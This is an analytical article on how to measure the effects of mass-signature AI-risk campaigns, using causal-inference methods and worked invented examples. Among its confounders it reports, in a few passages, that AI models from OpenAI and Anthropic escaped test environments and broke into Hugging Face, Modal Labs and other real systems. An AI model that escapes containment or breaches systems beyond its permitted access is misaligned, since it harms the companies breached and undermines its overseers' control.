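# Measuring the impact of mass-signature AI risk campaigns

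## The campaigns and the effects claimed for them

A mass-signature campaign collects names under a short public text and presents the list as evidence of support. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), such campaigns date mostly from 2023, when two nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), published texts warning of catastrophes as severe as human extinction. Some organizers accept only experts and public figures as signers, while others accept anyone with an email address and have collected tens of thousands of names.

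Organizers and sympathetic commentators credit these campaigns with headlines, hearings, shifts in opinion and new members. They may be right, but their claims are hard to check because AI has rarely left the news since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. New models, accidents, resignations and elections came in the same months as the petitions, and any of these could have led to a headline or a hearing on its own.

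### Four campaigns, and two for contrast

FLI published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. Signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Anyone could sign online, and more than 30,000 people did. No leading lab paused, and the six months ended in autumn 2023. The lack of a pause is weak evidence about whether the letter had other effects.

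Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which took nearly the opposite approach. It is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It has no addressee or deadline and proposes no policy. The signers were AI experts and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so it was not strictly a mass petition. It is included here because later organizers built on it. CAIS still hosted the statement in November 2026. On 18 November, the day before the AI company Anthropic went public, CAIS led a sharper one, the MisAnthropic Statement, which criticizes the company and has been signed by more than 1,000 people, according to CAIS's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes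 Public*.

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay in force until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build such AI safely and keep it controllable, and "strong public buy-in". FLI launched the statement with famous signers from left and right, then opened it to anyone. The list has kept growing, and FLI's index of its open letters gives a total of 134,015 signatures.

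The demand has also spread. FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 repeats it almost word for word, and the campaign group Ekō runs a page where the public can sign a version, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes the bill as a ban on developing and deploying such systems plus a temporary pause on advanced AI. Congress had not passed it by the end of November.

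Before-and-after comparisons of this campaign depend on its launch date, and two FLI pages give the wrong one. The campaign launched on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) ran at 4:01 a.m. UTC that day, and the Future of Life Institute's newsletter issue *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* gives the same date. FLI's index files the statement under 22 September 2025, a month too early. The launch press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), is dated 27 March 2026 on FLI's site, five months too late, although its first sentence has FLI launching the initiative "today".

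The newest of the four, Team Human, launched on 3 October 2026. Its founders are Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Drew Spartz, and its public faces are more than 60 online video creators, including Mark Rober and the channel Kurzgesagt. The campaign's statement on *Keep Humans in Control of AI* begins "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it" and calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Anyone can sign with a name, an email address, a country and a postal code. CAIS supports the campaign. Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology outlet, reported that the creators took no payment for signing, though CAIS separately sponsors videos on AI safety, which the creators must label as sponsored.

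Team Human tells signers that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) will deliver their names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels "this fall". Diario TI noted on 6 October that this had been promised but not yet done, and a CAIS press release of 8 October repeated the promise without giving a date. News searches up to 4 December 2026 found no report of a delivery, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no delivery took place, since staff could hand over a list without press coverage. The promised period also had not ended, since autumn runs until 21 December.

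Two other cases are useful contrasts. In Pacing the Frontier (28 July 2026), more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Straits Times, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). ControlAI, a campaign group that calls for a prohibition on superintelligent AI (ControlAI, *Superintelligent AI*), gathers the signatures of lawmakers themselves.

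### Five claimed effects

The claims that organizers and supporters make for such campaigns fall into five kinds.

1. Media attention. FLI's newsletter reported "worldwide coverage" of the Statement on Superintelligence and listed the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, The Guardian and the Washington Post.
2. Hearings and legislation. Team Human tells visitors that their voice "can compel governments to act", and its form asks for a postal code in order to send each signature to the signer's own representative.
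3. A wider Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without being dismissed as extreme. CAIS wrote in 2023 that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe AI risks and that its statement aimed to remove the obstacle. FLI's stated aim in 2025 was to create "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge is more than private agreement: each person also knows that the others agree. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, defended the statement on this ground and argued that it need not ask for any concrete short-term policy.
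4. Poll movement. Organizers tend to imply this claim by printing a poll next to the petition. FLI released one with its 2025 statement in which 64% of Americans thought that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Team Human cites 68% support for a pause and a ban, from a September 2026 poll. Since interviewers finished both polls before the campaigns launched, neither can show an effect of the campaign it accompanies. They are useful as baselines.
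5. List growth. A signature usually comes with an email address, which the group can use to ask for money, calls to lawmakers or attendance at a march. FLI's newsletter had "60,000+" subscribers in the issue that reported the 2025 statement, and FLI's site has since advertised "70,000+".

### Outputs, outcomes and effects

Separating these claims from the evidence for them takes seven terms. Team Human can illustrate all of them.

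An *output* is something the campaign produces. Team Human's outputs are its signatures, the participating creators' launch videos, the messages to representatives, and the delivery to lawmakers if it happens. An *outcome* is a change in the world outside the campaign, such as a committee hearing or a shift in poll answers. The site's most prominent number, more than 300 million subscribers, is the sum of audiences the creators already had, so it is neither an output nor an outcome. Diario TI pointed out that it doesn't count unique people or signatures.

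Whether a signature is only an output or also an outcome can depend on who signs. When a member of the public signs Team Human's list, that is an output. When a member of parliament signs ControlAI's statement, it is also an outcome, because a politician has taken a public position, which is the kind of change other campaigns are trying to bring about.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened had Joos, Gilpin and Spartz never launched Team Human, with everything else in the autumn of 2026 left as it was. Nobody observes it. The *effect* is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual:

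effect = observed outcome − counterfactual outcome

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 members of Congress speak publicly about losing control of AI in the two months after the launch, and that 36 of them would have done so anyway. The outcome is 40, but the campaign's effect is only the 4 who would not otherwise have spoken. The campaign might be tempted to cite the 40 in a press release. The effect can also be negative, for instance if a campaign led by entertainers makes some politicians less willing to be associated with the issue.

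An *attribution* is a claim that a stated amount of an outcome is the campaign's effect, such as "Team Human got four more members of Congress to speak about this." It requires an estimate of what would have happened without the campaign. A *contribution* is the weaker claim that the campaign was one of several causes. For a single event, such as one hearing, it is often the most an evaluator can defend. It still needs evidence beyond the campaign having been active at the time, such as a committee member citing the petition or an aide recalling that constituents' signatures got the topic onto the agenda.

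Team Human has an unusual number of *confounders*, other events that could have produced the same change at the same time. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. On 9 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could cause human extinction, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown within days. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of CAIS's own newsletter, reported on 15 September that public attention to AI risk had surged after Coxon's post. Team Human launched publicly 18 days later, on 3 October, so a chart of news coverage that starts at the launch starts near the peak of a surge that the campaign did not cause.

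More confounders appeared after the launch. In the November midterm elections, Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and lawmakers who expect to chair committees have already promised to investigate AI companies. The Center for AI Safety judged it "unclear how strongly AI impacted the results" in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. If a House committee holds a hearing on loss of control in February 2027, the organizers of Team Human will be able to say, truthfully, that it came after their campaign, but it will also have come after the election and the other confounders.

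A successful petition may also reflect concern that already existed. A day after Pacing the Frontier appeared, thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it raised his hopes "both by its impact and by the evidence it provides" that such a letter could win so much support. The letter could provide that evidence on its first day, even if it never changed a single decision, but nobody could have known much about its impact so soon.

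### "The letter came out, then the hearing was held"

This is the most common kind of impact claim, and the order of events is very weak evidence for it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Congress holds an average of two AI hearings a month, at random times unrelated to letters. Even a letter with no effect would then have a 1 − e⁻², or about 86%, chance of being followed by at least one hearing within a month. Causation can also run the other way, because committees schedule hearings in advance and organizers who know the calendar can time a launch to match.

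September 2026 shows how easily a campaign could be credited with a political response that something else prompted. Lawmakers from both parties called for new AI rules six weeks after Pacing the Frontier came out on 28 July, and a supporter of the letter could have credited it for their calls. But on 4 September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) had described a Congress too busy with other work to pass AI bills, with the Senate in recess until 14 September. Coxon resigned the following week. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reported that the lawmakers were responding to him, and that the reaction was broader than after earlier statements from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

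The employees' letter might still have contributed, perhaps by making Coxon's warning easier to believe, but showing that would take evidence beyond the dates. In this case, reporters recorded what the lawmakers were reacting to. Usually there is no such record, and the evaluator has to estimate what Congress would have done without the letter.

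## Estimating what would have happened without the campaign

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaign, so an evaluator has to estimate it from something the campaign did not affect, such as the weeks before launch, a similar topic the petition did not mention, or a place where people, by chance, did not hear about it. Most of these comparisons are unreliable for AI petitions because organizers launch when concern is already rising and many other events happen in the same weeks.

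### Launch timing

Sensible organizers launch a petition when people are ready to listen, so news coverage, lawmakers' statements and the other things it is meant to increase are already rising when it appears. Labor economists met a similar problem with job training. Ashenfelter (1978), in *Estimating the Effect of Training Programs on Earnings*, found that people who entered US training programs had usually seen their earnings drop shortly before. Some would have recovered without training, and a simple before-and-after comparison credits the program with that recovery too.

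Comparing concern about AI in March and August 2026 would wrongly credit Pacing the Frontier, the employees' letter of 28 July, with all the concern that had built up in the 16 weeks before it. Axios traced the build-up to 7 April, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. Meanwhile, the Trump administration spent two months restricting the release of new models (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks.

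The bias is the same whether or not the organizers timed the campaign on purpose, because it comes from the trend. Gathering more than 1,200 signatures inside rival companies probably takes a while, so the organizers may have chosen late July before anyone knew about the Hugging Face attack.

Timing can also bias the estimate downward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coverage of AI risk normally runs at 100 articles a day, and that a researcher's resignation raises it to an average of 400 in the first week. The excess then halves every week, so the next two weeks average 250 and 175. A petition launches at the start of the fourth week, when coverage would have averaged about 138 without it. If the evaluator's baseline is the average of the previous three weeks, 275, a petition with no effect appears to have suppressed 137 articles a day. If the evaluator instead extends a straight line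 fitted to those three weeks, the baseline is 50, and the same petition appears to have added 88 articles a day. Team Human was in roughly this position, since it launched 25 days after Coxon's resignation.

### July to October 2026

The second problem is crowding, and the months around Pacing the Frontier and Team Human show how bad it can get.

- **16 July.** In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. It did not yet know whose agent it was.
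- **20 July.** OpenAI described a separate incident in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-hosting site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).
- **21 July.** OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the Hugging Face attack, five days after the first disclosure, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted. About a week later Anthropic announced that its models, too, had broken out of tests and into real systems.
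- **28 July.** Pacing the Frontier came out. On the same day Reuters reported that OpenAI's agent had also got into a second company, Modal Labs, which Fortune (2026) confirmed.
- **4 August.** Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed the letter.
- **8 September.** Coxon announced his resignation on X, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) has him posting on a Tuesday, which was the 8th. Other accounts give the 9th, so anyone working with daily data should treat both days as affected.
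- **9 September.** California enacted the first state law on independent auditors of AI products. In the same week OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to The Indian Express.
- **12 September.** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him within days.
- **29 September.** President Trump and executives of six companies signed a voluntary safety accord, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported.
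- **3 October.** Team Human launched. Its supporter, the Center for AI Safety, held the final of an AI-themed songwriting contest in Oakland on the same day and co-hosted a retreat for actors and media executives from 6 to 8 October.

The weeks before each campaign are a poor baseline because they include other news. The two weeks before Pacing the Frontier, 14 to 27 July, include every Hugging Face disclosure up to that point. The two weeks before Team Human include the White House accord, and a four-week baseline also includes Coxon and Amodei. Shorter windows don't solve the problem, because news of the Modal Labs breach broke on the day of the letter.

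Gottheimer's endorsement shows that a petition's effect can be hard to separate from other causes even when a politician names the petition. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), he first cited the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins, which he said made clear the need for mandatory rules, and then said "That's why I support" the petition. He could not have endorsed the petition if it hadn't existed, but he might have called for those rules anyway.

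Crowding can be handled by adjusting statistically for the other events on the list, which is reasonable for events before the launch. Adjusting for later events can remove part of the campaign's effect. Amodei signed Pacing the Frontier, and six weeks later he published an essay whose title uses the letter's vocabulary. If the letter helped bring the essay about, headlines about the essay are partly an effect of the letter, and subtracting them would understate its impact. The evidence for such a link is thin, though. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that Amodei pointed to early signs of self-improving AI and to the Hugging Face incident, and *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) called Coxon's resignation the latest trigger for the industry's change of tone. Altman was also already talking about the need to "pace" AI the day after the letter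 came out, and by his account he had raised it with the White House.

### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series uses the campaign's own past as the counterfactual. The evaluator fits a trend to the outcome before launch, extends that trend past the launch date, and measures how far the later observations depart from it. The usual regression is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ

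Here Yₜ is the outcome on day t, such as the number of articles about AI risk, and T is the launch day. Dₜ is 0 before launch and 1 from launch onward, and εₜ is random noise. β₀ is the starting level of the pre-launch trend, and β₁ is its daily growth. The level term, β₂, is the jump on launch day, and the slope term, β₃, is the change in daily growth afterwards. The estimated effect on day t is therefore β₂ + β₃(t − T).

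In this invented example, the daily number of articles about AI risk rises by two each day, from 100 on day 1 to 138 on day 20. A petition launches on day 21. The daily counts for the seven days starting at launch are 300, 270, 240, 215, 190, 170 and 155, a total of 1,540 articles.

Coverage was already growing by two articles a day before the petition launched. An evaluator who uses the average of the first 20 days, 119, as a flat baseline would expect 7 × 119 = 833 articles in the launch week and attribute the other 707 to the petition. If that growth had continued without the petition, the week would have brought 140 articles on day 21, 142 on day 22 and so on up to 152, for a total of 1,022. Using this baseline reduces the petition's estimated effect to 518 articles, because 189 of the 707 are attributed to the earlier growth.

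Fitting the regression to all 27 days gives an estimated effect of about 153 extra articles on the first day (the level term), which shrinks by about 26 articles each day after that (the slope term). The seven daily effects add up to the same 518. The fitted effect is negative on the seventh day, although the actual count that day was three articles above the old trend. Straight lines fit news spikes badly, so for a burst of a few days it is better to add up the daily gaps between the observed and projected counts than to use the slope term.

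The method works only if the old trend would have continued without the petition. A petition can violate this in several ways:

- The launch may come when coverage was about to change direction, as in the example of the resignation.
- Another event may fall on the launch date. A regression has only one variable for "after 28 July", so it cannot tell Pacing the Frontier from Modal Labs.
- The campaign may leak into its own baseline. Organizers recruit famous signers for weeks in advance and brief journalists before launch. Bloomberg Law's story on the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence ran at one minute past midnight New York time, which suggests that reporters already had the text. Any early talk raises the baseline and makes the effect look smaller.

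Real daily counts are also noisier than the invented ones. Newspapers publish less at weekends, and a big story one day usually means more stories the next, so standard formulas that treat 20 daily counts as 20 independent observations will understate the uncertainty. A simple check is to repeat the whole calculation for each of 200 earlier dates, as if the petition had launched then. If 30 of those 200 fake launches show an "effect" of at least 518 articles, then a gap that large turns up 15% of the time without a petition. The share could easily be that high for AI, because coverage of it varies so much.

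### Difference-in-differences

A difference-in-differences design adds a second series that the campaign should not have affected:

effect = change in the affected series − change in the comparison series

An event that changes both series by the same percentage then doesn't affect the estimate. In the invented example, the evaluator might use articles about AI chips as the comparison. Based on its earlier trend, that topic would have had 500 articles in the launch week, but it had 600, or 20% more. Something that week, perhaps a new model, was increasing AI coverage in general. If it increased risk coverage by the same 20%, the counterfactual rises from 1,022 to about 1,226 articles, and the petition's estimated effect falls to 314.

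| Counterfactual (invented example) | Expected articles | Credited to the petition |
|---|---|---|
| Flat baseline | 833 | 707 |
| Projected trend | 1,022 | 518 |
| Projected trend, plus the comparison topic's 100 extra articles | 1,122 | 418 |
| Projected trend, raised by the comparison topic's 20% | 1,226 | 314 |

The third row uses the same comparison, but with the assumption that the outside event added the same number of articles to both topics instead of the same percentage. The data can't show which assumption is right. Assuming equal percentages usually makes more sense when one topic is much bigger than the other, but since the choice changes the estimate by 104 articles, the evaluator should make it before seeing the results.

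This method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two series would have moved together without the campaign. Evaluators usually check that they did so before launch. That check is necessary but doesn't protect against a new event that affects the two topics differently. An AI agent breaking into Hugging Face, for example, gives journalists far more reason to write about loss of control than about chips. If such a story appears in launch week, subtracting the change in chip coverage removes only a little of its effect, and evaluators will attribute the rest to the petition.

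The opposite failure is spillover, in which the campaign also raises the comparison series. Reporters who cover a petition on AI risk may also write about the companies' chips and data centers, so subtracting coverage of those topics removes some of the real effect. Closely related topics share more of the same outside influences than distant topics do, but they also pick up more spillover. Reporting results for both a close and a distant topic gives readers some idea of how much the choice matters.

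Comparing places avoids some of this, but an online petition is open to people everywhere at once. Advertising is easier to limit to certain places. In March 2026 FLI released its Pro-Human AI Declaration during an $8 million advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. An evaluator could compare the change in those five states with the change elsewhere. This would estimate the effect of the advertising only, because the declaration was national news that reached both groups of states.

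Even that estimate would have problems. FLI said it chose states where people already felt AI's economic impact, so concern there may have been growing faster anyway. All five states also elected a senator in November 2026, and candidates' advertising could have changed opinion on AI. The campaign's start date is unclear. According to the AFP article on TAG24, the advertising started in March, but Combs (2026) reported on it in *'Protect what's human'* on 9 February. If an evaluator used February as the "before" period, some voters might already have seen the ads.

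### Synthetic control and Bayesian structural time series

When no single comparison series resembles the affected one, a weighted mixture of several might. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, used this approach to study a California tobacco-control program that voters approved in 1988. No other state's cigarette sales had followed California's closely, so they built a "synthetic California", mostly from Utah, Nevada, Montana and Colorado, weighted so that its sales tracked the real state's before the program. By 2000, annual sales in the real California were about 26 packs per person lower than in the synthetic one.

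For a petition, the evaluator would collect daily coverage of perhaps 30 other topics, such as nuclear weapons, gene editing, data privacy and pandemics, and find weights wⱼ that satisfy

(AI risk coverage before launch) ≈ w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + w₃₀X₃₀, with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and the weights adding up to 1

The same weighted average after launch is then the counterfactual. The method needs the pre-launch match to be good, the match to reflect shared causes instead of coincidence, and the petition to have no effect on coverage of the 30 topics. A good match is hard to get for AI. A weighted average can't be higher than its highest component, and in a month like September 2026 AI risk may have had more coverage than any topic in the pool. Converting each series into a percentage of its own average for the previous year helps with differences in size, but it doesn't help if nothing else in the news was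 growing as fast. A smaller problem is that CAIS's Statement on AI Extinction Risk names pandemics and nuclear war in the same sentence as AI, so stories about it would probably have been counted under those topics too.

Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Causal Impact Using Bayesian Structural Time-Series Models*, combined the comparison series with a flexible trend. In simplified form, the model is

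yₜ = μₜ + βxₜ + εₜ
μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + δₜ + ηₜ

The first line splits the outcome yₜ into an underlying level μₜ, a part βxₜ predicted by the comparison series xₜ, and noise. The second line lets the level drift each day by a trend δₜ, which can also change over time, plus a random shock ηₜ. The evaluator can add a weekly cycle. After fitting the model to the days before launch, the evaluator uses it to simulate thousands of possible continuations without the campaign and subtracts each one from the observed counts. The spread of these differences gives an interval for the effect. The interval is wider for later days because the drift makes them harder to predict.

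The Brodersen team, all at Google, tested the method on an online advertising campaign that ran in a randomly chosen half of US market regions, so they could compare its estimate with experimental results. The model estimated that the campaign raised clicks by about a fifth, close to the experimental result. They got nearly the same answer when they ignored the regions without advertising and used search data for related terms instead. This second test is encouraging for petitions, which rarely have a region the campaign didn't reach, but it covers only one campaign, and an advertiser's clicks are steadier than news about AI.

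The comparison series still have to be ones the campaign did not affect. Google searches for "AI safety" would predict coverage of AI risk well, but a petition also increases those searches, so the model would count part of the petition's effect as something that would have happened anyway. The interval also doesn't account for the chance that other news breaks on launch day. If OpenAI discloses another break-in that day and nothing in the comparison series reflects it, the model can return a narrow interval around the wrong estimate.

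### Natural experiments

All these methods are meant to correct for organizers choosing when and where to campaign. In a natural experiment, the timing or location depends on something close to chance, so there is less to correct.

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and colleagues, 2013) used rainfall to estimate the effect of rallies held by the Tea Party, a conservative US protest movement, across the country on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing taxes. Counties with large rallies were probably more conservative already, so comparing them directly with counties that had small rallies would reveal little about the rallies' effect. The study instead compared counties that had been about equally likely to get rain that day, some of which got at least 0.1 inch and some of which stayed dry.

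Rain roughly halved attendance at the rallies. In the 2010 midterm elections, Republicans received fewer votes in the rainy counties, by about one percent of the population, and members of Congress from places with better rally weather went on to vote more conservatively. One wet day in April probably could not have changed an election 18 months later except through the rallies. Rain kept away fewer than one person per thousand residents, so the estimates imply more than ten lost votes per missing protester. But rain may also have shortened speeches, reduced local press coverage or discouraged those who came. In that case, the figure per protester is too high, even though the effect of the rain is real.

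*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) used competing news to test whether media coverage affects US government relief for natural disasters. It covered about 5,000 disasters between 1968 and 2002. Serious disasters get more coverage and more relief, so a simple correlation between the two doesn't show that coverage leads to relief. But coverage also depends on what else happened that day, which has nothing to do with how badly the victims need help. The study measured competing news by the time that US television news gave to its top three stories, and also looked at disasters during the Olympic Games. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day. The most likely explanation is that coverage itself affects relief decisions.

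Competing news is also the most promising candidate for petitions. An evaluator could gather every open letter and petition on AI since 2023, record how busy the news was on each launch day, and compare those launched on busy days with those launched on quiet ones. The competing story has to be unrelated to AI, so the Modal Labs breach would not qualify, because it changes opinions about AI directly. It also has to be a surprise, such as an earthquake or a sudden death in a royal family. Organizers avoid predictable events like elections and the Olympics if they can, and those who can't are probably less experienced. There have been perhaps a few dozen notable AI letters, compared with 5,000 disasters, so only a very large effect would be detectable. This method would measure only the effect of the coverage that letters receive, so signatures that bring no coverage would need a different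 test.

Rain is of little use for studying online campaigns, because bad weather probably keeps too few extra people at their screens to matter. If the sign-up page went down in some countries for the first six hours, those countries could serve as a comparison group, provided the fault had nothing to do with demand. Outages usually do depend on demand, though, because servers fail when too many people visit them.

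An official threshold can also provide a comparison. The UK government responds to petitions on Parliament's website that reach 10,000 signatures, and a committee considers a debate for those that reach 100,000. A petition that closes with 99,000 signatures presumably has about as much public concern behind it as one that closes with 101,000, so comparing many such pairs would isolate the effect of crossing the threshold. But organizers can see the count, and determined ones will make a last push at 99,000, so any difference in outcomes may partly reflect their determination. This method can't be used for petitions that groups host on their own sites, such as FLI's and Team Human's, because they have no official threshold.

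### What to fix before launch

Most problems with this kind of estimate are much easier to prevent than to correct. An organizer who wants to know whether a campaign worked has to decide several things before it starts and record them with a date, preferably in a public registry such as the Open Science Framework.

The first is the baseline, and a year of daily counts is much better than the three weeks in the invented example. Three weeks is enough to see a slope but not how often the series jumps on its own. A baseline covering the 12 months before 28 July 2026 would include the Mythos announcement in April and the call for a pause mechanism in June, so an evaluator could see how high each one pushed coverage and how quickly the coverage faded. The fake launch dates also come from that year.

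The evaluator next chooses the indicators and marks one as the main one. A campaign could track articles, searches, speeches, hearings, donations and a dozen other things, and some will rise by chance. If an evaluator tests 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance that at least one looks like a success is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The definition of each indicator should be just as firm. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, recorded that another open letter, about AI models whose weights anyone can download, appeared shortly before Pacing the Frontier. Counting articles that contain "AI open letter" would mix up the two.

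The choice of event window, the period over which the evaluator looks for an effect, can change the estimate considerably. In the invented example, the petition adds 518 articles over seven days, or 74 a day, but 384 over the first three days, or 128 a day. Both figures are correct, so a press officer who chooses the window afterwards will probably choose the shorter one, which gives the higher daily average. The right window depends on the outcome. A week may be enough for news coverage, but a hearing can take months to arrange, and a longer window leaves room for more confounders.

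Before launch, the organizer should also record the comparison series and the choice between percentages and absolute numbers. The series are worth testing on an earlier event. If coverage of AI chips did not change when Anthropic announced Mythos, it is unlikely to change with the next shock to AI-risk coverage, and the organizer should choose another series. From launch day, somebody should also log the dates and times of other relevant events, because reconstructing them months later means relying on articles that disagree, as they do about the date of Coxon's post.

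The most valuable decision is to randomize some part of the rollout. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, showed that this is possible with real news organizations, using 48 mostly small US outlets. In each experiment, a few outlets agreed to publish stories on the same policy area. The researchers chose two weeks and randomly assigned the stories to one of them, using the other as the comparison. Over the publication week, the stories increased Twitter discussion of the subject by about 63% of a normal day's volume. Outside events were as likely to fall in one week as in the other, so their effects tended to cancel out over dozens of repetitions.

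An organizer could also randomize a launch date by naming two acceptable weeks and tossing a coin. Researchers would learn little from one petition launched this way, but the combined results from several groups would be free of launch-timing bias, provided the groups kept to the coin's choice even when a dramatic incident made the other week more attractive. Organizers would find that hard because they want to launch when people are paying attention, which is the source of the bias.

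Later stages of a campaign are easier to randomize because doing so doesn't require giving up a big opening day. FLI could have listed ten states that suited its advertising and advertised in five drawn at random. There are 252 ways to draw five states from ten, so if the five largest shifts in opinion had then been in the states with advertising, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 1 in 252, or about 0.4%. Team Human's more than 60 creators could publish their follow-up videos in randomly assigned weeks.

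CAIS staff could also randomize when they deliver the signatures. They could sort them by House district, using the postal codes that Team Human's signers give, and send the lists to a randomly chosen half of the 435 House offices first and to the rest two months later. They would then count how many members in each half spoke about control of AI during those two months. A new model or another break-in would affect both halves alike. Offices talk to one another, which would reduce the difference somewhat, and the test could detect only a large effect. If 10% of members in the second group spoke up, the share in the first group would have to be nearly 20% for a test of this size to usually detect the difference.

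## Signatures and list growth

A signature total is the number of completed forms minus the entries the organizer later removed. Organizers usually present it as the number of people who support a demand, but the two numbers can differ a lot because most supporters never see the petition and some signers don't agree with the text.

Signers of the 2023 pause letter had a wide range of views about it. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, emailed 143 of the early signers and heard back from 37. Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and an anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. Most wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention to how fast AI was moving. The paper was MIT coursework and was not peer reviewed. Only about a quarter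 of the people contacted replied, so we can't use the results to estimate what share of all signers agreed with the letter. But the replies are enough to show that the number of signatures is not the number of people who wanted a six-month pause.

### What inflates a total

The pause letter also attracted false names. Paul (2023) reported in The Guardian's *Letter signed by Elon Musk demanding AI research pause sparks controversy* that FLI at first had no procedure for verifying signers. The list included China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, neither of whom had signed. LeCun said publicly that he did not support the letter. False signatures in famous people's names are the easiest to catch, because journalists check them and the people themselves object. Invented names of unknown people would probably have gone unnoticed.

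The Future of Life Institute now checks every signature it publishes with email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. It labels signers "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have announced their signature publicly. Email verification shows that somebody controls an inbox, but not that the name is real. An outside evaluator could check the names by contacting 300 randomly chosen signers. If all 300 are genuine, the share of false names on the whole list is probably below 1% (with no false names in a sample of n, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is about 3/n). A list of 100,000 could still contain up to 1,000 false names. Signers who don't reply could be fake or busy, so the evaluator should report them separately.

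Duplicates are more common than false names, and filters that compare email addresses miss people who sign with two addresses. Coalitions make the problem worse. FLI and Ekō are among the backers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). A Change.org page, *Protect People, Not Big Tech's Profits*, collects names for the declaration, and Ekō's own petition has a button labeled "Sign The Declaration". Anyone who signs both will appear twice in a combined total unless the groups compare their lists. They can do that without exchanging addresses by running each address through the same one-way scrambling function (a hash) and comparing the results.

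The counter on the site for the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence includes 5,000 signatures from Ekō's version of the petition. On launch day, an Effective Altruism Forum member who shared the statement guessed that Ekō's version had lighter checks. Even if all 5,000 were duplicates or fakes, removing them would reduce the counter, which stood at 71,390, by only 7%.

Signatures that come from advertising can be genuine, but their number depends on the budget as well as on public concern. A group that spends twice as much will usually collect more names even if nobody's opinion has changed. A total is therefore hard to interpret unless the organizer reports how many signatures came from ads and what the ads cost.

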